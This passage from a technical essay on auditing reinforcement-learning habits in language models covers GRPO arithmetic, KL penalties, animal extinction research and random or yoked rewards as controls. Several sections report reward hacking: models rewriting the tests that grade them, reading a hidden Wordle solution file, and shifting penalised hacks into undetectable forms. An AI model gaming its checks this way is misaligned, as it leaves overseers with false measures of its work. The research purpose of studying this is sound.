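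GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps somewhat. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when each of G rollouts earns one of two rewards, 0 or 1, and k of them earn 1, the size of the update is proportional to

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

GRPO divides the advantages in each group by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For eight rollouts, this is 0.5 when successes and failures split evenly and 0.33 when only one rollout differs from the rest. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the average update at a success rate of 0.99 is about 18 times smaller than at 0.5 for groups of eight, and about 5 times smaller for very large groups. These averages include groups that give no update because all their rollouts get the same reward. Under Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, the average update is 25 times smaller. In their simulation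 of 6,000 problems, the quarter with the lowest initial success rates reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO.

Because of the division, a penalty of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a penalty of 1 when all the answers in a group are correct and differ only in the habit. When some answers are wrong, a penalty of 0.01 has almost no effect on the advantages, because the rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 1. So a small penalty mostly affects training on questions that the model already answers reliably.

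When only one of eight rollouts avoids the habit, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, compared with −0.38 for each of the others. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) highlights this disproportionate weight. The update also reinforces whatever else that rollout contains, so an auditor may replace one habit with another.

DAPO, another variant, discards groups with identical rewards and samples new ones. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which describes a model for judging image quality, reports that 15.75% of GRPO groups had identical rewards. DAPO removed them all but needed 1.866 times as many rollouts and about 40% more time per epoch, so the developers went back to GRPO. If an agent showed the habit 99% of the time, an auditor would have to sample about 13 groups of eight to find one with differing rewards.

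An auditor could instead make the habit less common before she resumes training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that use fine-tuning to raise or lower the probability of a particular string before reinforcement learning begins. The auditor could reduce the habit's frequency to 50% in one copy of the agent and leave it at 99% in another. If further training makes the habit collapse in the first copy but barely changes it in the second, the penalty works, but the second copy rarely encounters the alternative.

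### Penalties for drift and bonuses for variety

Two common additions to the reward can also change a habit. GRPO's penalty for drift from a reference model is called a KL penalty, and β sets its strength. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the policy that is best under such a penalty:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

For the two-action policy with a cost c, this means that the odds of the habit are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(−c/β). Suppose the reference is the finished agent, with the habit at 99%, and β is 0.02. With a cost of 0.02, the best policy still shows the habit 97% of the time, and with a cost of 0.1 it does so 40% of the time. Even unlimited training would not take it lower. (The formula assumes an unnormalised reward. GRPO rescales rewards from group to group.)

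In reward hacking, a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success. *IR³* (2026) proposes removing this behaviour by training the model further on a cleaned reward, with a KL term that keeps the corrected policy close to the original. If the original is the model that learned the hack, the KL term will also make the hack harder to remove.

If the reference is the model from before reinforcement learning, and that model showed the habit 5% of the time, the penalty instead pulls the policy back towards 5%, even when all the rewards in a group are identical. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more outputs, has a similar effect. With two actions and a neutral reward, it pushes the habit towards 50%.

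A decline under a neutral reward therefore has at least two possible explanations. The original reward may have been sustaining the behaviour against these pressures, or the behaviour may have been fading anyway. To tell these apart, the auditor can train a second copy with the same penalty and bonus but the original reward. If the behaviour was fading anyway, it will decline in that copy too.

### What extinction does to animals

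Most of the well-known side effects of extinction in animals depend on the animal noticing that the reward has stopped. A language model in ordinary GRPO can't notice this because it never sees its scores, so there is little reason to expect those effects in it.

An extinction burst is a temporary rise in the frequency or force of a response just after rewards stop. *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion* compared how hard people pressed a button in the last minute of reward and the first minute of extinction. Bursts are hard to measure even in this simple task, because three of ten participants in the yoked groups had also pressed unusually hard at the start of sessions while rewards continued. In the two-action policy, a penalty produces a steady expected decline in the behaviour, with no burst. If a model shows the behaviour more often just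 after the reward changes, chance or a side effect of the new reward is a more likely explanation than anything resembling frustration.

Extinguished responses can also return with time alone, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* cites an experiment by Quirk in which rats learned to fear a signal and then went through extinction. The researchers tested different groups after 0 to 14 days, and rats tested after longer delays showed more fear. Nothing similar happens to a saved model, because its weights don't change in storage.

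Resurgence is a closer match. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) defines it as the return of an extinguished response when conditions worsen for a more recently rewarded alternative. For example, a therapist might stop rewarding a child's aggression and teach the child to ask for attention with a picture card. If adults later ignore the card, the aggression may return. *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding* cites research that found resurgence in as many as 76% of cases in which clinicians rewarded the alternative less often.

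A softmax policy can do something similar without memory of the old reward. Suppose penalties have reduced a habit to 9%, a replacement has risen to 90%, and everything else makes up 1%. A developer then penalises the replacement until it falls to 10%. If the habit now earns the same reward as everything else, the expected updates favour whichever of the two is already more common, so the habit rises to at least 81%. But if the reward becomes equal for all behaviours, including the replacement, as in the last phase of a resurgence experiment, there is no expected update and the habit stays at 9%.

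*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a pattern in coding tasks that looks like resurgence but has a different cause. While the reward stayed the same, models first tried and failed to rewrite the tests that graded them, then went back to solving the problems, and later succeeded in rewriting the tests.

### Intermittent rewards and persistence

Animals often persist longer after rewards stop if the rewards were intermittent beforehand. *Avian Emotions* describes this effect as ubiquitous across many species. *Affective–associative two-process theory* sets out one explanation, that persistence depends on how many expected rewards fail to arrive. A pigeon that received food after every peck has evidence of a change almost at once, while one that received food after one peck in ten has to peck many more times to get similar evidence.

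According to *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, Redish and colleagues reproduced the effect in a reinforcement-learning agent that used the time since its last reward to judge which situation it was in. An agent that can't observe its rewards can't do this. In the two-action policy, past rewards matter only through the value of p they produced for the habit. An intermittent bonus is smaller on average, so the same amount of plain policy-gradient training would leave the habit less entrenched and easier to remove, the opposite of what happens in animals.

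Behavioural momentum theory seems to contradict the animal finding, since it predicts more persistence after richer rewards. Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2018), in *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory*, use a model that, when there is no alternative reward, reduces to

response rate at time t / original rate = 10^(−t(a + d·r)/√r)

The behaviour declines at a speed of a/√r + d√r, where r is the earlier rate of reward, a is the effect of ending the contingency, and d reflects how noticeable the change is. More frequent rewards therefore slow extinction until r reaches a/d. Beyond that rate they speed it up, because their absence is obvious.

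Fisher and colleagues applied the theory to four young people with autism who hurt themselves or others. They rewarded the destructive behaviour less often before treatment, rewarded communication less often during treatment, and made the treatment longer. When rewards stopped, less destructive behaviour returned than after the traditional treatment. Because they made all three changes together, the result doesn't show which one mattered.

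*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* points out that the same theory predicts noncontingent rewards can reduce a behaviour while making it more persistent. So a low response rate in animals under noncontingent reward doesn't guarantee rapid extinction later. GRPO has no equivalent, because a bonus that every rollout receives has no effect.

A language model with a record of earlier episodes can also persist in a behaviour without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten consecutive games of Wordle with a hidden file containing the solution. Once a model had read the file, it almost always read it again. This pattern could also arise if some runs were more prone to cheating from the start. Either way, an auditor who wants to know whether a habit persists in the weights should clear the agent's memory before each test.

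### Retraining with length under control

Singhal and colleagues documented in 2023 that learned rewards correlate with answer length. ODIN, a 2024 method, separated length from quality within the reward model. Later methods have not always removed much of the correlation. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports reducing it from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest among the methods compared, and then training policies on the corrected rewards. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect longer answers being better. But if the reward model still favours length for its own sake, a policy's continued wordiness under this reward isn't evidence that it would stay wordy once length was no longer rewarded.

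Lamparth and colleagues applied a stronger correction. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens, with λ at 0, 4 or 8 and four runs at each value. Between the lowest and highest penalty, answers shortened from an average of 204 tokens to 170. The other changes were less welcome:

| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
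| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty had left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy the same as in the original model, so the penalty caused the deterioration.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that the penalty shifted the pressure of training from length to confidence, another feature that the reward model favours. A simpler mechanism might also contribute, since expressions of doubt take up tokens and a length penalty therefore discourages them even if the reward model has no preference about confidence. Scoring answers with the doubts replaced by neutral text of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

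The penalty was also fixed, not based on an estimate of how much the reward model favoured length. It may have outweighed that preference, so that the total reward favoured shorter responses, which would make the experiment closer to a reward for omission than to extinction. Because the researchers started from a model that had not trained on this reward, their result is better evidence of which habits arise under a length penalty than of whether an established habit persists.

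An estimate of how length affects reward can mislead if it compares answers to different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a method by Huang and colleagues that fits a curve relating reward to answer length and subtracts it. Across all the answers in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the method reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 for five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, the four state-of-the-art models then had negative correlations, three of them stronger than before. On GSM8K, all five had positive correlations. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so training with these corrected rewards could encourage short answers to one kind of question and long answers to another.

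They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without overcorrecting or shifting the pressure to another feature. Showing this requires measuring both the quality of the trained policy's own answers and other features of them that the reward might favour. Twelve of the works reported better quality in those answers but did not report the other features.

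### Correcting a reward partway through

It is hard to find experiments that establish a habit through reward, then make the reward neutral towards the habit and track it. Researchers who want to remove a habit usually add a penalty or restart training.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies from scratch on repaired rewards. These policies generally did well, but in a glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. Comparing an old and a new reward therefore requires runs of the same length, and a longer pair to check whether the result lasts.

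*Countdown-Code* (2026) comes closer to a continuation test. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on examples that included reward hacks, which gave it a tendency to hack, then applied reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty whenever they detected a hack. Hacking stayed below 20%, and performance on the real task kept improving. When they removed every hacking example before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Because the tendency came from imitation, the experiment doesn't show how a tendency produced by reward would respond.

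A penalty can also shift a behaviour into forms that are harder to detect, so an auditor who counts only the original form would wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studied tasks in which a detector could recognise some forms of a hack but not others. When the researchers penalised the detectable forms, the policies ended up using the undetectable ones at a high rate. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a similar result in simulated systems of rules, where developers closed loopholes as models found them. In environments based on pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, models adapted to the wording of each patch and kept the underlying exploit.

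### Deleting examples or correcting them

Supervised fine-tuning is a useful comparison because developers can either remove examples of a habit or replace them with examples of something better. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. On 150 new tasks that a model could game, a judge model gave the fine-tuned model an average hacking score of 63.5 out of 100, compared with 20.9 for the original model.

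Deleting a quarter of the hacking demonstrations lowered the score by only 0.2 points. Replacing the same 151 demonstrations with good-faith answers to the same prompts lowered it by 21.0 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 34.0) and improved the quality of the model's work. The evidence comes from only three training runs per condition and one judge, and the 21.0-point drop fell just short of a stricter threshold of 21.3 points that Epifano had set in advance for this experiment.

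After deletion, the data still contained 454 hacking demonstrations and no good-faith answers to tasks of this kind. In *Countdown-Code*, where deletion worked, the researchers removed every hacking example. Partial deletion leaves fewer demonstrations, but they still teach the model to hack, whereas replacement shows it an alternative.

The two-action policy suggests why this matters more for an entrenched habit. When the habit's probability p is 0.99, one supervised example of the habit raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p, or 0.01, so deleting the example removes very little. One example of the alternative lowers the logit in proportion to p, or 0.99. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of 1 lowers it in proportion to p(1 − p), or 0.0099, because the model rarely produces the alternative by itself.

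Epifano also tested whether further training could repair models that had learned to give bad medical advice. These models also gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of unrelated questions. After 107 more training steps on corrected medical answers, the rate fell to 2.4%. The same number of steps on ordinary chat data instead lowered it to 14.9%, so without this control the corrections would have seemed about twice as effective as they were.

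## Random and yoked rewards as controls

In 1948 B. F. Skinner gave pigeons food every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing, and they developed odd routines. Some turned counterclockwise around the cage, some tossed their heads, and some stepped or hopped from side to side. He attributed the routines to accidental reinforcement. If a bird happened to be turning when food arrived, it turned more often, so it was more likely to be turning when food next arrived.

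If Skinner was right, noncontingent reward is a poor control because it creates habits of its own. The same problem could arise if an auditor trained a language model on random scores, since a phrase might coincide with a few high scores by luck and then become more common in the model's output.

Skinner pointed out that each bird had its own routine, which a habit of the whole species would not explain. He also withheld food until one bird had almost stopped stepping from side to side. When he started the deliveries again, it began walking around the cage and never went back to stepping. But Ingvarsson and Fernandez point out that most of his evidence was anecdotal. Skinner's paper contained only one quantitative record, a count of steps.

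### Accidental reinforcement or elicited behaviour

Other researchers trained pigeons to peck a key for food and then delivered the food at similar intervals regardless of pecking. In many of these experiments pecking declined, often almost to zero. The birds had been pecking often at the switch, so free food should have followed many pecks and kept them pecking. Pecking sometimes continued when coloured lights were present, but that may have been autoshaping.

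However, *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) cites experiments in which three earned rewards were enough to keep animals responding after the food became free. So accidental reinforcement may occur, even if it doesn't usually last.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated Skinner's experiment but recorded many kinds of behaviour over several days. In the middle of each interval between feedings, the birds circled, pecked at the floor or moved along the front panel. Just before food was due, they turned to the food hopper and pecked in and around it. The researchers found little evidence that accidental pairings with food had produced this final behaviour.

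Timberlake and Lucas (1985) found similar regularity in nine experiments. After eating, nearly all their birds turned away from the hopper and circled, then came back partway through the interval. There they stepped, bobbed their heads and pressed their breasts against the wall. In one test, the researchers withheld food if a bird was near the hopper during the last three seconds of the interval. The birds still tended to press against the wall, even though food could no longer closely follow the pressing.

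Timberlake and Lucas concluded that food delivered at regular intervals triggers a compressed version of a pigeon's natural foraging. Evidence from other birds supports this conclusion. On the same kind of schedule, ring-necked doves behaved much like pigeons, while chickens scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild counterparts do when foraging.

People do not reliably develop superstitions when rewards arrive regardless of what they do. Ono gave 20 students three levers and delivered rewards on a timer, and only three of the students developed consistent superstitious behaviour. Other experiments asked people how much control they thought they had. Their answers are weak evidence of accidental reinforcement, because a belief about control may come from instructions or from their own reasoning.

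Killeen (1978) asked whether pigeons can tell if they caused an event. A lit key sometimes went dark because the bird pecked it and sometimes by itself. The bird then chose between two side keys, which in effect meant "I did it" and "I didn't do it". The pigeons were right in 80–90% of trials, and they favoured whichever answer brought the larger reward. Killeen concluded that superstition comes from a bias towards acting as if a contingency exists, not from an inability to detect its absence.

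Gomes-Ng and colleagues repeated this with six pigeons and three kinds of event: the key going dark, three seconds of food, and three seconds of darkness in the whole chamber. The birds were fairly accurate about the key, less accurate about the blackouts, and close to chance about food. The errors after food, the event Skinner used, do not clearly support his account. Birds that wrongly credited themselves with the food should have chosen "I did it" too often, but these birds showed no such bias and mostly favoured the key on the right. They may also have lost track of the answer because they had to turn away from the keys to eat.

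On balance, these experiments suggest that behaviour under noncontingent reward is often a response to the situation rather than a product of accidental reinforcement. In ordinary training, a language model doesn't receive its score as input, so the score can't elicit behaviour. But the prompt can elicit behaviour, which random updates can then make more or less common.

### Random rewards that improve a model

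In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with several rewards. Each reward was 1 or 0. They then measured accuracy on MATH-500, a standard benchmark.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
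| Incorrect label | A particular wrong answer that the original model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | Nothing in particular; each answer had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Only the random reward is independent of the model's response. The format reward depends on how the model presents its answer, and the incorrect-label reward depends on the answer itself. When the researchers set the probability of a random reward to zero, training did not change the model, because GRPO makes no update when every response gets the same reward.

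The gains did not carry over to most other models. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every non-random reward, including the one for wrong answers. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models improved markedly only when correct answers earned the reward. Meta's Llama 3 models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. Smaller models were also less likely to benefit from random rewards. An auditor who used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the baseline for a Llama model would therefore expect far too much change.

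Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. After training with any of the spurious rewards, it did so in about 90% or more. An auditor who saw only the run with correct-answer rewards might have concluded that the model wrote more Python because doing so earned reward.

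The increased use of Python can't account for the whole gain in accuracy. The original model was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of answers without it. If those rates had stayed the same, raising the share of answers that used Python from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and using Python in every answer would have added 11.5. Random rewards added 21.4 points, so accuracy must also have improved within answers with code, answers without it, or both.

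### Clipping, contamination and model strength

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to the cap that GRPO puts on changes, known as clipping. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout, and let A be the rollout's advantage. The token contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

to the objective, where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2 and A is positive, there is nothing to gain from raising ρ above 1.2. If A is negative, there is nothing to gain from lowering it below 0.8.

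The limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token that starts with a probability of 0.9 can reach the lower limit, at 0.72, but not the upper one, which would be a probability of 1.08. A token that starts at 0.05 can reach both, at 0.04 and 0.06. Random rewards push each token up as often as down, but the limits block some decreases and no increases for tokens that were already common, which favours those tokens. This could have helped Python to spread in a model that already used it in most answers.

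But clipping doesn't seem to be necessary. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained versions of OLMo 2 with random rewards and recorded when a token went outside the clipping limits. In one set of 30 runs, no token did, yet accuracy rose by more than 10 points in five of the runs, with the largest rise from 16.0% to 85.5%. In their later experiments, tokens went outside the limits in only about 0.24% of training steps. Clipping may still have mattered more for Qwen, since the two groups trained different models in different ways.

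Contamination is another explanation, and the evidence for it is good for Qwen. Random rewards did not reliably help on Wu and colleagues' fresh arithmetic problems, whereas correct rewards produced lasting gains. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, a mathematics competition, fit this pattern. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct ones by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the models' knowledge cutoff, rewards other than correct ones changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

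*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) intervenes on individual layers and neurons to find where the model recalls memorised answers. It argues that middle layers retrieve the answer and later layers adapt to the result. It also reports smaller gains on LiveMathBench, which it tentatively attributes to better formatting or previously unused ability. Mao and colleagues saw some large gains on newly generated problems, so memorised benchmark answers can't be the whole explanation. But their models had probably seen similar problems, because OLMo 2's later training data included school-level mathematics.

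*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping bias doesn't explain the gains and attributes them to the model's strength instead. Suppose each answer in a group of 16 has an even chance of a reward. If the model is right 90% of the time, fewer than one wrong answer per group is rewarded on average. If it is right 10% of the time, about seven are. Random rewards should therefore do less harm to a strong model, though this reasoning doesn't explain as well why they would improve it.

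In the same paper, the researchers found that performance could improve whether entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, rose or fell. Clipping tends to reduce entropy, which might help the model settle on its best answers, but this finding suggests that lower entropy isn't enough to explain the gains.

### How a policy drifts without a direction

Random rewards produce an expected update of zero, but each update is computed from only a few rollouts, so it can be nonzero by chance. Suppose a group has four answers, two of which contain "as expected", and a coin toss decides each reward. Of the 16 equally likely reward patterns, five make the phrase more common, five make it less common, and six do not change its frequency.

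Over a long run, the increases and decreases rarely cancel exactly. If updates are about the same size, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of updates, so after 500 updates it is about 22 times the size of one update. The phrase may spread to most answers in some runs and vanish in others. Further updates then hardly change its frequency, as with any behaviour that is nearly universal or very rare.

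Skinner's pigeons received food and never lost any, so in the process he imagined, an action that became more frequent coincided with more food. GRPO differs because a phrase that becomes more common coincides with more low scores as well as more high ones, so its spread gives it no further advantage.

The average over many runs can change too, even though the expected update is zero. Take a habit with a probability of 0.90, and suppose that chance moves its logit up or down by 1. The probability becomes either 0.96 or 0.77, which average 0.86. A habit that starts at 0.10 ends at 0.04 or 0.23, and the average rises to 0.14. Mao and colleagues give the general approximation for a smooth measure of behaviour f:

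expected change in f ≈ (η²/2) × tr(H × C)

Here η is the learning rate, H describes how f curves as the weights change, C is the covariance of the updates, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. A rare habit can therefore become more common on average without any reward for it. Real training can also change how common the habit is in other ways, because optimisers such as AdamW rescale each update using earlier ones, and many runs include weight decay.

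Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Mao and colleagues prove this by comparing two runs that share every random draw but have different answer keys. Training never uses the key, so the two runs are identical at every step. The same argument applies to a candidate feature, because a coin toss doesn't depend on the feature, however an auditor defines it.

Choosing the best run afterwards brings in information about the answers. Picking one of eight runs can add up to three bits, since three yes-or-no choices identify one of eight. Even one bit is enough to choose a nearly perfect model over a useless one.

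### Two learners and the same rollouts

Mao and colleagues propose that the gains depend on reachability, which they define as how far a model can improve from its current state with a given training procedure, supply of information and budget. For random rewards they measure it as

Δ = expected accuracy after random-reward training − accuracy before

They tested whether this depends on the model being trained or only on the answers it produces. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, after 5 billion further tokens of more task-focused data. The experiment ran as follows:

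1. Each checkpoint, with its weights frozen, wrote four answers to each of 500 arithmetic word problems.
2. A coin toss gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. A copy of each checkpoint trained on the stored answers and rewards for 500 updates. Another copy of each did the same with the other checkpoint's answers.
4. The researchers repeated this 16 times with new answers and coin tosses, which made 64 training runs.
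5. They tested every trained model on the same 200 new problems.

Within each repetition, both learners received the same answers, rewards and initial values for the small set of added weights that training could change. Any differences in what they learned must therefore come from the checkpoints.

| Answers from | Learner | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Median accuracy after | Best accuracy after |
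|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 11.5% | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 19.0% | 57.0% |

Nearly all of the later checkpoint's mean gain on answers written by the weaker model comes from its best run, which went from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average, and the median run got slightly worse. The definition of Δ uses expected accuracy, so the mean is the right estimate of it, and the best run shows only that a gain this large is possible.

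The evidence that the learners differ is stronger when both train on the later checkpoint's answers. The later learner then gained 10.7 points more on average (95% interval 3.3 to 19.0), compared with 3.9 points more on the earlier checkpoint's answers (95% interval −5.1 to 14.8). Only one of six prespecified tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. That test compared the learners when both trained on the earlier checkpoint's answers. It showed that the later learner's accuracy changed by a larger amount, whether up or down, but not that the later learner improved more.

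The results also depend heavily on how the researchers scored the answers. A model sometimes answered the question and then invented another one, and the main scoring rule could pick up a number from the invented question. When the researchers ignored everything after the start of a new question, the earlier checkpoint's initial accuracy was 41.5% instead of 2.5%, and the later one's was 14.5%. Scored this way, the earlier checkpoint fell to an average of 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on whose answers it trained on, and the later one rose to 38.4% or 39.3%. Random rewards had clearly changed both models, but part of the change was in how they presented answers. An auditor who measured only the final score could mistake a change in how a model ends its answers for an improvement in ability.

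The learners responded differently to the same answers, which is a problem for any account based only on the quality of a model's own answers. But the experiment doesn't contradict *Exploration vs Exploitation*, which analyses models that train on their own fresh answers. It also doesn't identify what in the later checkpoint made the difference. So far, reachability measures that difference more than it explains it.

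### Training on questions made of random tokens

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues kept the random rewards but changed the training questions. They used a later checkpoint from the same stage of training, with an initial accuracy of 20.5% on real arithmetic problems. Some copies trained on an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, followed by random tokens. Others trained on random tokens alone. For comparison, some trained on real arithmetic questions, and some on non-mathematical questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, with the same mathematics instruction.

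| Training prompt | Runs | Mean accuracy after | Median | Best | Runs that ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and arithmetic question | 32 | 14.0% | 6.8% | 78.0% | 15 |
| Instruction and MMLU question | 16 | 23.3% | 18.5% | 86.5% | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 13.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 20.5% | 23.0% | 0 |

Training on gibberish with random rewards usually doesn't improve a model's arithmetic, but it evidently can, since one run went from about 20% to 68.5% accuracy. In the runs with the instruction, average accuracy fell by about three points. Accuracy changed by more than 10 points in half of those runs and in none of the runs with random tokens only. Four runs with the instruction gained more than 10 points, compared with none without it, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

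The instruction therefore made the outcome less predictable without making it better on average. A plausible reason is that it elicited the style of a worked solution even when there was nothing to solve, and random updates then strengthened or weakened that style. Without the instruction, the updates acted on text that had little to do with arithmetic. Similarly, the pigeons' situation determined which behaviours appeared. The researchers also removed digits and words such as "solve" and "number" from the prompts without the instruction, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the instruction's effect.

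Mao and colleagues' results may also explain why Shao and colleagues saw no improvement in OLMo 2. On real arithmetic questions, only 3 of Mao and colleagues' 32 runs gained more than 10 points, and the average fell. Someone who trained only one model this way would probably have concluded that random rewards have no effect or make the model worse.

### Random rewards after real ones

Mao and colleagues also compared random with correct-answer rewards at many points in OLMo 2's training. A very early checkpoint gained about half a point with either reward. At the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random ones by 4.3. Soon afterwards, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points, with the gain coming from four of eight runs. The researchers call these stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic, or self-taught. The last name seems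 to overstate the effect, since average gains at the 12 checkpoints in that stage ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three.

Another experiment resembled those in which trained pigeons began to receive free food. Five copies of a model received correct rewards for 50 training steps and then random rewards for 450. Three finished with accuracy between 54.0% and 90.5%. The other two had reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100 but fell to 1.0% and 3.0% by the end. In five copies that were instead rewarded for wrong answers during the first 50 steps, accuracy did not exceed 27.5% at any evaluation.

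Switching from real to random rewards can thus preserve a behaviour or destroy it. Five runs per condition are too few to estimate how often each happens, but they show that a single collapse is poor evidence that the behaviour depended on its reward, since drift can also cause a collapse.

### Yoking one model to another

A drawback of coin-toss rewards as a control is that, late in training, the copy trained on them would still be drifting on nearly every question while the copy rewarded for correct answers hardly changed. When a model is right 99% of the time, a correct-answer reward gives an update in only about 8% of groups of eight answers, because in the other groups every answer gets the same score. Coin tosses give an update in more than 99% of groups.

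Yoking largely solves this. Suppose the first copy earns 1 for five of its eight answers to a question. The partner writes its own eight answers to the same question and receives the same eight scores in the same order. Because the order of independently sampled answers is arbitrary, each score is unrelated to the answer that receives it, and the partner's rewards are in effect random. Each group still contains as many 1s as the first copy earned, so the two copies get updates on the same questions. The match isn't perfect, because Church's bias can still arise once the copies diverge.

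An auditor could instead shuffle one copy's own scores within each group, which is simpler because it doesn't need a partner. But that copy may not improve as the normally trained one does, and its groups would then contain a different mix of scores. Yoking avoids this by keeping both copies on the same reward schedule.

Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) studied an arrangement that looks similar, in which a passive agent learns from another agent's experience. But the passive agent receives the other agent's actions as well as its rewards, so the contingency between actions and rewards remains intact. The passive agent cannot try its own actions and learn from their results.

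| Arrangement | Whose answers | Whose rewards | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The learner's | The learner's | Intact |
| Yoked partner | The learner's | Another copy's | Broken |
| Passive learner | Another agent's | Another agent's | Intact |
| Mao and colleagues' stored answers | A frozen checkpoint's | Coin tosses | Broken |

A passive learner, which trains on another agent's answers, can help to show whether a habit depends on the agent's own exploration. Suppose an agent begins to overuse the phrase "as expected". In ordinary training, the phrase would appear in its next answers, where a penalty could discourage it. A passive learner doesn't train on its own answers, so its overuse is never penalised. If the phrase spreads in the passive copy but not in the active one, the lack of correction is a likely cause. A yoked partner can't show this, because its rewards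 don't depend on whether it uses the phrase.

### What a random-reward arm adds to an audit

Training with random or yoked rewards shows how much a behaviour changes when the reward doesn't depend on it. Suppose the share of answers containing "as expected" rises from 5% to 40% under the real reward and from 5% to 15% under yoked rewards, averaged over several runs. The link between the behaviour and the reward accounts for about 25 of the 35 points. An auditor who compared the trained model only with the original would have attributed all 35 points to the reward.

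Both arms of the comparison should use the same questions and settings. Mao and colleagues' comparison of correct and random rewards did not meet this condition, because the random-reward runs also included a small extra term in the training loss. The comparison also needs enough runs. If a habit appears in none of eight random-reward runs, the 95% interval for its true frequency still extends to 37%. The auditor should report every individual run as well as the average, because one extreme run can dominate the average.

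She also has to decide how much of the reward to randomise. Randomising all of it shows whether the habit can develop without a useful reward. But it also stops the reward from teaching the model to give correct answers, and the phrase may be a by-product of better answers. If she suspects one bonus, she should randomise only that bonus and keep the reward for correct answers.

The real reward may favour a habit even if the habit spreads just as far under random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote more Python under random rewards, so the increase didn't require a reward for correct answers. But its answers with Python were right more than twice as often as those without, so a reward for correct answers would usually have favoured Python too. Either process might have been enough to make the habit nearly universal, and if it were nearly universal in both arms, comparing the final frequencies would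 show little about the reward's contribution. The auditor would learn more by comparing how fast the habit spreads, or by starting from a model in which it is less common.

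## Changing what a model believes is rewarded

The tests so far cover features that an auditor can point to, such as a phrase, a label or the length of an answer. A capable language model could instead learn to work out what its grader will approve and produce that, in which case the candidate feature is the grader's approval. The grader is whatever scores or checks the output, such as a set of unit tests during training, an evaluation script, or a monitor after release.

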